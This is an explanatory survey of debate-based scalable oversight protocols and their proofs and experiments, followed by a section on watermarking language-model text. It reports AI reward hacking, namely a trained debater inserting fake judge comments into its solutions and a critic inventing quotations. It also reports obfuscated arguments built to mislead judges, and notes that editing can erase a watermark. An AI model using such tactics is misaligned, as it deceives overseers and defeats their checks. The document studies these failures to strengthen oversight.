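All these judges are programs that everyone can inspect, and the proof of IP = PSPACE, the theorem about a single prover, depends on this. The verifier rewrites a logical formula as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions also have values when x is 2 or 17, numbers that stand for neither true nor false. The verifier questions the prover about randomly chosen numbers like these, because a false claim about the formula will almost always lead to a wrong value that the verifier can catch.

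This doesn't work if part of the formula is a human judgment. A scientist can say whether a study is badly flawed, but she can't say what her answer would be if one letter of the study were equal to 17. She is an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be rewritten as arithmetic. This is why IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that other famous theorems about checking proofs also fail when the computation can consult an oracle.

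The 2018 debate theorem relativises. Its proof matches Alice's and Bob's moves to "there exists" and "for all" and does not depend on how the judge H works. If H can ask a person questions, the formula keeps the same form, and a computer that can ask the same questions can still search every line of play.

A drawback of debate is that it requires two competing AIs instead of one. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that assuming two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. It therefore begins to study single-prover proofs for computations that consult an oracle.

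### Debaters with limited computing power

A more practical weakness of the 2018 theorem is that it limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. Honest Alice might need an exponential number of steps to make her case, which no real AI could take. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore introduced doubly-efficient debate, which requires that the honest side be able to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must also do much less work than the debaters.

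The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. One AI, Alice, carries out the plan, writing down every step, including her prediction of what a person would say about each study. The other AI, Bob, challenges one step, perhaps her decision to leave out a particular study, and people judge only that decision.

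Alice and Bob can predict human judgments from what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions take up people's time. If the whole review takes T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to about T × log(T). The number of questions people have to answer is the same for twenty studies as for twenty thousand.

People often disagree about whether a flaw is serious, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Alice might estimate that three-quarters of raters would call the study flawed. She and Bob then jointly generate a random number that neither can bias, and use it to decide whether the review continues as if the answer were yes or no. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of raters and checks whether the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters.

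A dishonest Alice could exploit this by shifting every estimate by a tenth of a percentage point over a thousand steps. Each shift would be too small for Bob to prove, but together they might change the conclusion. The theorem therefore covers only stable computations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number K. If no human answer's probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves nothing once K reaches about the square root of T.

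A constant number of ratings can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even if K were 1. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and the paper's computer-checked version uses different ones. The theorem shows only that the number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the task. It isn't an estimate of how many ratings a debate would need in practice.

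Doubly-efficient debate covers questions that come with a procedure to follow, like the caffeine review. It also covers problems where the AI has to propose its own plan or solution, as long as it can give an argument that people could check step by step given enough time. The time limit applies to debating the solution and not to finding it, which may be much harder.

These classes are narrower than PSPACE, but they include much of what people would want from an AI adviser. They leave out conclusions that an AI can reach but can't justify in a human-readable argument of reasonable length. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider whether such conclusions exist. Human reasoning and AI reasoning are both computations, so on a widely held view of computing, translating one into the other should increase the number of steps at most polynomially. But squaring the number is a polynomial increase, and it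 would turn a million steps for the AI into a trillion for people, which even the AI may be unable to write down.

A natural remedy is for Alice to expand only the step that Bob disputes. But this allows obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters may know that there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it.

### Claims that have no formal statement

A more basic objection to debate follows from Aaronson's point that the hardest part may be expressing an AI's good behaviour mathematically. If the debaters have no exact statement to argue about, it isn't obvious what the theorems guarantee.

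Supporters of debate can reply that the judge's answers replace a definition. Nobody has to define "clear methodological flaw" before the caffeine review, because people decide whether a particular study has one when the debaters disagree. Similarly, a debate about whether an AI is safe might reduce to whether one action in its records was harmful. A person can often answer that without a general theory of harm, and a relativising theorem applies whatever the answers are.

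This is a good reply, but it weakens the guarantee. The debate gives the answer people would have reached by checking every step, and that answer may be wrong. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly. Doubly-efficient debate can handle raters who disagree with one another, but a majority vote won't help if most of them make the same mistake. The paper leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

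Debate can also fail for lack of evidence. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same could be true of debates about whether an AI will behave well in situations it has never encountered, unless the debaters can point to something in its past behaviour or weights that the judge can check.

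## What happens when neither side can find the flaw in an argument

A debate can expose a bad argument only if the honest side can point to the wrong step. In 2020, Beth Barnes's experiments with human debaters at OpenAI showed that this is sometimes impossible. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described how dishonest debaters could build long arguments with a fatal error that nobody could locate, including the debaters themselves. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could only tell the judge that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

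### Arguments about icebergs and train tracks

For the physics debates that led to cross-examination, Barnes's team recruited judges online. Many of the first judges paid little attention, so the team began screening for people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't work out the answer on their own.

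Cross-examination was one of several rules that the team added to stop dishonest tactics. Another replaced wins and losses with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. With only wins and losses, if an honest debater gave a claim its correct probability of 98% and a liar said 99.99%, the liar would look better whenever the claim turned out to be true, which is 98% of the time. But the team found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

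Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Alice defends each claim with two more of the same kind, each time using a new statement that is about as likely to be true as false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and she doesn't know which one either.

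The team did something similar in plain English for every physics question it was studying, including puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The mistake seemed hard to find without reading every claim.

The judge could not pick out dishonest arguments by their length and intricacy, because honest arguments about the same questions were long and intricate too. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Whichever side is lying, the judge hears one debater say the risk of an error is small and the other say it is large, and nearly every claim the judge checks is correct.

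The honest debater may have good grounds for suspicion, such as a physicist's feeling that a problem shouldn't need such a messy approach. But a judge who hasn't solved hundreds of physics problems can't check that feeling. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that debate is at best extremely inefficient at bringing out this kind of knowledge. If a model's only reason for a claim is that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data, someone would have to go through that data to check the claim.

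### Why limited computing power matters

The 2018 debate theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the lie. Years before Barnes's report, Irving and others had pointed out that debate might fail without this assumption. Her experiments showed that people could often make arguments in ordinary language that looked honest but had a flaw neither side could find.

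Factoring gives a cleaner example. Fast tests can show that a number x isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims it is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know she is lying. But Bob has to pick a range that contains a factor, then the right part of that range, and so on until he finds the factor. If he could do this reliably, he could break RSA encryption.

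Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would cause trouble in practice, because the judge could learn to reject arguments of that sort. But it does show that training better debaters may not be enough, since lying takes Alice almost no effort and an equally capable opponent may be unable to refute the lie.

They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a class that theorists believe is much smaller than PSPACE. MA contains the claims that have a complete written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time using random numbers. Developers could establish the same claims without a debate by asking one AI for its whole argument and having a checker read it. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments but has a similar limitation, since Alice has to write out every step.

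The problem extends beyond debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that any method in which AIs help supervise themselves beyond human ability has a good chance of running into it. An AI may be able to assemble the evidence for a false claim but not the evidence against it, so the false claim goes unchallenged and is accepted.

### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The first version of their paper defined a key condition incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and all six co-wrote the July 2026 revision, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

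Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then picks one sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. She earns points if Bob's new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she predicted, and more points for a bigger contradiction. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

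Suppose Alice obfuscates with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice earns very little, because she can't show that Bob's doubts are misplaced. In ordinary debate, she would have won unless Bob happened to pick the false sub-claim.

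The drawback is that a dishonest Bob can attack a sound argument by slightly doubting every sub-claim. Suppose a conclusion requires all of 100 sub-claims to be true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance. Those estimates are consistent with exactly one sub-claim being false, in which case the conclusion is certainly wrong. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that still supports its conclusion when each part is slightly in doubt.

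Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be right has a ρ of 100. If an argument concludes that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

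Stability matters only for an honest Alice, because a dishonest Alice loses on average whether or not her argument is stable. If every argument Alice can find for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. This failure is unhelpful, but it is usually better than certifying a false claim. To make a stable argument in code review, for example, Alice would have to supply enough overlapping tests to show that her program works even if Bob doubts each one.

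The guarantee is weaker than in earlier kinds of debate. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who does well against it, and the proof constructs him by training him against that Alice until she can't distinguish his probabilities from the truth. The same Bob might do badly against a different Alice. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so a well-trained Alice could still get a small fraction of them wrong.

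The amount of computation Bob needs is another difficulty, because it includes a factor of 8 to the power of q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99. Alice therefore has to break her argument into only a few pieces at a time, even when the evidence naturally comes as a long list of studies.

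### Letting Bob object to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these limitations. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses immediately, or pick a sub-claim at random, using a rule described below, for Alice to break down next. After a fixed number of rounds, a person checks the one simple statement that is left, and Alice loses if she got it wrong.

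Their example is an AI that does research in social science. Alice wants to show that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept it if most of the correct papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching a lie.

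Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Bob therefore objects that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong.

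To measure fragility for arguments that aren't simple majority votes, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total across all sub-claims is called the fractional block sensitivity, again written ρ. It also defines stability in prover-estimator debate. In the example, Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, because Alice's conclusion changes only if the answers for at least 17 of them are reversed. The total is 66/17, or just under 4.

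Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

If the debate has d rounds, Bob has to succeed d times in a row, so the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose every claim rests on 99 sub-claims with a ρ of 4, and the argument is five levels deep. One run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 4,700 runs are enough to catch it 99% of the time. Checking the whole argument would mean looking at 99⁵ statements, or about 9.5 billion. Repeating the debate is far less work, but thousands of runs would still be a lot for each answer.

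Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins every time, and an honest Bob can follow the same rule against every Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because neither AI has to keep adapting to the other's latest strategy. However, Alice still has to know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up, and someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

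Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is wrong with probability ε must consult at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ human judgments, including any that Bob predicts for himself. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and a 1% error rate, that is about 1,000. If the checker consults far fewer, there will be some set of judgments that would reverse the conclusion but that the checker is unlikely to look at, so a true argument and a false one can look the same. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument in advance and has an honest Bob to help.

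Getting around this limit would require information about how human judgment works, or a way to exploit Bob's own ability to solve problems. The proof of IP = PSPACE opens the black box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment in the same way.

### Doing without the second AI

These protocols still need two AIs. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT worry most about relying on one of the two to be truthful, because lying may not always be harder than refuting a lie. They therefore ask what a single untrusted AI can prove about a computation that depends on human judgment or a large database.

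Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan showed in 2025 that no efficient single-prover method works for all computations that consult an oracle. For example, if a conclusion depends on a million unrelated oracle answers, and changing any one of them would reverse it, the verifier has to check all million, so the prover's help saves no work.

Chen, Kalai and Xi get around this by considering robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The AI first lists every question put to the oracle during the computation, with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list afterwards without breaking the cryptography. It then gives a short proof that the conclusion follows from the list. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the AI to reveal them and checks the answers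 with a person.

If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers. If more than 1% of the answers on the list are false, the chance that the 200 checked answers are all correct is less than 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and repeating the process reduces it further. If 1% or less of the list is false, robustness guarantees that the conclusion is right. The number of checks is the same whether the list has ten thousand answers or ten million. This version is secure only against an AI with limited computing power. Another version does not need that assumption, but it requires more checks when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

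A different method works for fragile computations if the oracle follows a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, which matches the database on its real entries and also has values between them. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at relatively few points, so if the AI lies about even one entry, its polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random point, and the verifier can catch the lie with one query. The method suits databases better than people because human judgment has no such values in between.

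Robustness is a demanding condition, as the paper's opening example shows. An AI writes a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one of a thousand clauses is disastrous, checking 200 at random will probably miss it. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy, such as by taking the majority view of several people on each passage. This helps if people make occasional mistakes, but one bad clause still makes the contract bad. The same is true of a program with one security hole, or of the laws in which Robert Moses hid a few powerful phrases. Stable debate has this limitation too. These methods are much better suited to questions with a lot of overlapping evidence, such as whether a drug works.

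The verifier must also have a description of the computation, even if the computation is too long to carry out. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to check an AI on a task that nobody knows how to do. They also say researchers still need to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

Another approach is to train a model to prove its own answers. Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced such self-proving models in 2024. After giving an answer, the model takes part in an interactive proof with a fixed verifier, which rejects false answers with high probability on every input. Training affects only how often the model succeeds in proving its true answers, so poor training doesn't make a user who relies on the verifier more likely to accept a false answer. As *How to Avoid Debate* points out, this works only for computations that already have interactive proofs,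 which rules out most questions of human judgment.

Prover-verifier training is a looser version of the same idea. Developers reward a model for answers that a weaker verifier can check, partly hoping that people will find them easier to follow too. The verifier is usually another trained network, so it can judge ordinary text, but there is no proof that the model won't learn to fool it.

### Tests with language models

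The theorems assume that the debaters play well and that the judge gives the right answer to simple questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with real judges, including 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

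Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI arguing for an assigned answer, a set-up called consultancy, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The experiment was designed so that about half the participants would start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Guessing would be right half the time, so more than half of the 16.3-point gain only brought people up to chance. A weighted vote among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

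AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss the debates in panels. When the judges on a panel were all alike, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in mixed panels. How AI judges behave matters for training because companies would probably use them for most debates, since people are too slow.

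In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train the debaters, as Irving and his co-authors originally intended. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge thought her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique before the judge decided and whose reward went up as Alice's went down. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the judging and the rewards, and used them only to measure the results.

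Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking. She inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and later almost all of them did. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

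Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded Alice for correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of a small gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with debate didn't fall later. Without correct answers to compare with, developers can't tell when a model has passed its peak, so they can't stop training there.

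The debate worked only because Kenton and colleagues restricted Bob. In early experiments, he learned to impress the judge with ever longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. With an even weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, even though she too used bold type and accusations.

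They also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge that they were wrong. This problem differs from obfuscation, where Bob doesn't know which step is wrong. The main experiment didn't test obfuscation either, since Alice and Bob exchanged only one or two messages about each solution and never broke it down into smaller and smaller claims.

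In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, Alice's accuracy improved, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the full prover-estimator protocol with trained language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They call this the first such test and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

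Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate helped only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues add, from the same team's results, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate can therefore fail to help because the judge is too weak to follow it or is already as good as the critic at this task.

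Studies from 2022 to 2024 had found similar results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Khan and colleagues in 2024, got better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Another 2024 study led by Kenton found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then reported the first significant gains in judges' accuracy from training models to debate, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

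Large-scale training already uses a method closely related to debate. Li and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues trained models to write mathematical proofs by using one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. The second critic makes it harder to win by inventing flaws, as Bob did in the DeepMind experiments. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a flaw in a proof is usually a definite mistake that another model can confirm.

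Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of debate, while people can argue for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. He doesn't expect superintelligent models to have this weakness, so he thinks current experiments can't show how debate between them would go. The experiments also can't show whether the deep, recursive debates in the theorems would work. In the same interview, Irving said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments, although he co-wrote the paper on prover-estimator debate.

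This makes it hard to rely on debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched a safety case based on debate. Any such case has to show that the AI learned to debate well, that debating well made it honest, and that it will stay honest in use. Prover-estimator debate offers a partial test of the training, because an honest Alice with stable arguments is guaranteed a minimum average score. If she scores lower, training has failed. But that minimum is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or 1/4,096 for a five-level argument with a ρ of 4, and such a small difference would be hard to detect with judges who sometimes make mistakes.

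## How a text can carry a hidden mark without losing quality

Whether a particular model wrote a text is a simpler question than whether an answer in a debate is right, because it has a definite answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. The company that runs the model could find out by storing all the model's output and searching the records. But in his 2022 lecture Aaronson pointed out that even a search service that returned only yes or no might reveal what other people had been using the model for.

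Another option is to train a second AI to recognise machine-written text. Such classifiers have attributed parts of the Bible to AI. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) notes that false accusations are more common for people who aren't native English writers. Aaronson told Filan in 2023 that a given classifier should also get worse as language models improve, because they learn to predict what a person would write.

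A watermark avoids both problems, because the company adds a signal while the model is writing and later looks for it. Aaronson devised his scheme in autumn 2022. He recalled in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that he never published a paper about it, but the field took it up anyway, and Google and Anthropic now use related schemes.

### Replacing the dice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens. At each step, the neural network takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token. After "The ball rolls down the", for example, "hill" gets more than 99%. An ordinary program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token. Companies usually set it higher, so the same prompt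 can produce an enormous number of different answers.

Aaronson's scheme replaces only the random draw that selects each token, leaving the network and its probabilities unchanged. For each candidate token i, a pseudorandom function takes a secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate, and produces a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The program then computes rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) for every candidate, where pᵢ is the model's probability for that candidate, and picks the candidate with the largest value.

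Suppose the model gives "quick" a probability of 0.75 and "fast" a probability of 0.25, and their r values are 0.5 and 0.9. "Quick" scores 0.5^(1/0.75), or about 0.40, and "fast" scores 0.9^(1/0.25), or about 0.66. The program therefore writes "fast", even though the model gave "quick" a higher probability. An unlikely token has a larger exponent, which lowers its score, so it is chosen only if its r is close to 1.

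"Fast" still wins exactly a quarter of the time. It wins when r₂⁴ is larger than r₁^(4/3), which means r₂ is larger than the cube root of r₁. For a given r₁, the chance of this is 1 minus the cube root of r₁. The cube root of a random number between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average, so the overall chance is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

The same holds for any number of tokens. The chance that rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is below some value x is x^pᵢ, so its density at x is pᵢ × x^(pᵢ − 1). The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that all of their values are below x is x^(1 − pᵢ). Multiplying this chance by the density gives pᵢ, whatever x is, so token i is chosen with probability pᵢ. To anyone who can't tell the pseudorandom numbers from random ones, each choice looks the same as it would without the mark.

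Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, writes the rule in an equivalent form. The program adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the largest total. The Gumbel scheme is named after this distribution.

### Finding the mark

To check a text, the company uses the key to recompute r for each token. The detector doesn't need the model's probabilities or the prompt, which it usually won't have. The tokens in a marked text tend to have high values of r, because a high r made them more likely to be chosen. Aaronson's detector gives each token a score of ln(1/(1 − r)) and adds up the scores. An r of 0.5 scores 0.69, and an r of 0.99 scores 4.6.

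In unmarked text, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1 per token. If every token in a marked text is an even choice between two candidates, the chosen token is the one with the larger r, and the average score is 1.5. With ten equally likely candidates, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

A marked text with a hundred choices between two equally likely tokens therefore scores about 150, compared with 100 for unmarked text. The standard deviation for unmarked text is 10, so the gap is five standard deviations. An unmarked text would reach 150 only about six times in a million, but about half of marked texts would also fall short of it, so a practical detector needs a lower threshold or a longer text. The gap grows in proportion to the text's length, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so with 400 such choices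 the gap is ten standard deviations.

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal with a few hundred tokens. It computed each r from a group of five tokens, the candidate and the four before it. Changing a token gives a new r to every group that contains it, so changing every fifth token would wipe out the signal. Shorter groups survive more editing, but they recur more often, with the same r each time, which makes the bias easier to notice. Aaronson advised guessing how often people will change a token and using the longest groups that fit between the changes.

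### Predictable text

A model can't watermark an answer if it has no choice about what to write. If "4" is the only acceptable token after "2+2=", writing anything else would be a visible change, and writing "4" is no evidence of a watermark. The Gumbel scheme handles this case automatically, because a token with a probability of 1 is chosen whatever its r is. Its r is therefore as random as in unmarked text, and its average score is 1. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves almost as little room for a mark, with perhaps some freedom in the spacing. Computer code leaves more room than it seems to, according to Aaronson, because programmers can choose variable names and write either a+b or b+a.

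Entropy measures the freedom in choosing each token, in bits. An even choice between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy, a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% has about 0.08 bits, and a choice with only one possible token has 0 bits. Aaronson proved that if the average entropy per token is δ and the detector may be wrong with probability α, the number of tokens needed to detect the mark grows like log(1/α)/δ². Reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the required length, while halving the entropy quadruples it.

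When the choice is 99% to 1%, marked text scores 1.048 per token on average, compared with 1.5 when the choice is even. It would take about 10,700 of these uneven choices to produce the five-standard-deviation gap that 100 even choices give.

Lattimore, of Google DeepMind, found a detector that should do better on predictable text because it gives more weight to surprising tokens. A token with a probability of 1% is hardly ever chosen unless its r is about 0.99 or more, so the rare surprises in a marked text provide much of the evidence. Aaronson's score for an r of 0.999 is 6.9. Lattimore's is based on 1/√(1 − r), which is about 32 for the same r, up to a cap that depends on the length of the text. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* had made a related point in 2025. The paper treats the Gumbel scheme as one member of a larger family and finds that the best members for predictable text are those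 in which very large scores are more common.

Suppose every choice is between a nearly certain token and an alternative with a small probability β. The text length needed for detection grows roughly like 1/β with Lattimore's detector, whereas Aaronson's bound grows roughly like 1/β². Lattimore also proved that no scheme that works without access to the model's probabilities can do much better, assuming those probabilities vary independently from one token to the next. That assumption doesn't hold for real text. The theorem also leaves out constant factors, so a company can't use it to work out how far a requirement of a few hundred tokens could be reduced.

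A company that wants a stronger signal can change the model's token probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that picks a random-looking set of "green" tokens before each word and makes them somewhat more likely. The detector then counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the boost raises the share to 70%, marked text will contain about 140. A company can make the mark as strong as it likes by increasing the boost, which it can't do with the Gumbel scheme. But a larger boost makes the model produce more words that it otherwise wouldn't have, so quality may suffer.

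### What "undetectable" means

The Gumbel scheme keeps the probability of each single token the same, but a user who sees many answers could still notice repetition. If someone asks the same question twice and both answers begin with the same four tokens, the model's probabilities for the next token are the same, and so are all the values of r. The two answers will therefore be identical to the end, whereas the original model's answers would soon diverge. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness to reduce this repetition, but that weakens the mark.

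Christ, Gunn and Zamir wanted a guarantee that covers any number of answers. Their definition works like the game cryptographers use to define secrecy. A tester gets access to the original model and to a second system, which is either the original again or the watermarked version. The tester may send any prompts to both and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. A watermark is undetectable if no polynomial-time tester can identify the second system noticeably more often than by guessing.

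This definition also rules out any loss of quality that a program could measure. If the mark made poems or tax advice measurably worse, the tester could use that measurement to win. Christ and Gunn argue in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) that a company can't otherwise verify that a watermark is harmless, because people use models for too many things to test them all.

A simple scheme almost meets the definition. The model writes an answer, and a program applies a keyed pseudorandom function to the whole answer. If the result doesn't start with ten zero bits, the model discards the answer and writes another. The detector applies the same function to a text and checks for the ten zeros. One unmarked text in 1,024 will pass by chance. If answers vary enough that the same one rarely comes up twice, nobody without the key can tell marked answers from unmarked ones. But the model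 has to write about 1,024 answers for each one it delivers, and halving the rate of false alarms doubles that number.

The main construction by Christ and colleagues is much faster. The model writes the beginning of each answer with true randomness, and the program counts the random bits used. After, say, 128 bits, the opening is almost certainly different from that of any other answer, so it can serve as a label. From then on, each r depends on the key, the label and the position in the text. Since labels almost never repeat, the values of r almost never repeat either. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible place. An answer that never uses enough random bits gets no mark.

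This guarantee depends on the randomness that went into a particular answer, which Christ and colleagues call its empirical entropy. The model's average entropy would be misleading. For example, a model that stops immediately 99% of the time and otherwise writes an extremely long random string has huge average entropy, but 99% of its answers are empty and can't carry a mark.

This scheme needs a lot of text to detect the mark with high confidence. For an answer of L bits, detection requires an empirical entropy that grows like λ√L, where λ is a number that sets the level of security. If λ is 128, the published detector needs about 34,000 bits of text, or 2,000 GPT-4 tokens, even if every bit is as random as a coin toss. Normal prose is far more predictable, so it would have to be much longer. A company that accepted more false alarms would need less text. Christ and colleagues leave open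 whether a better scheme could reduce the requirement without giving up any of the guarantees.

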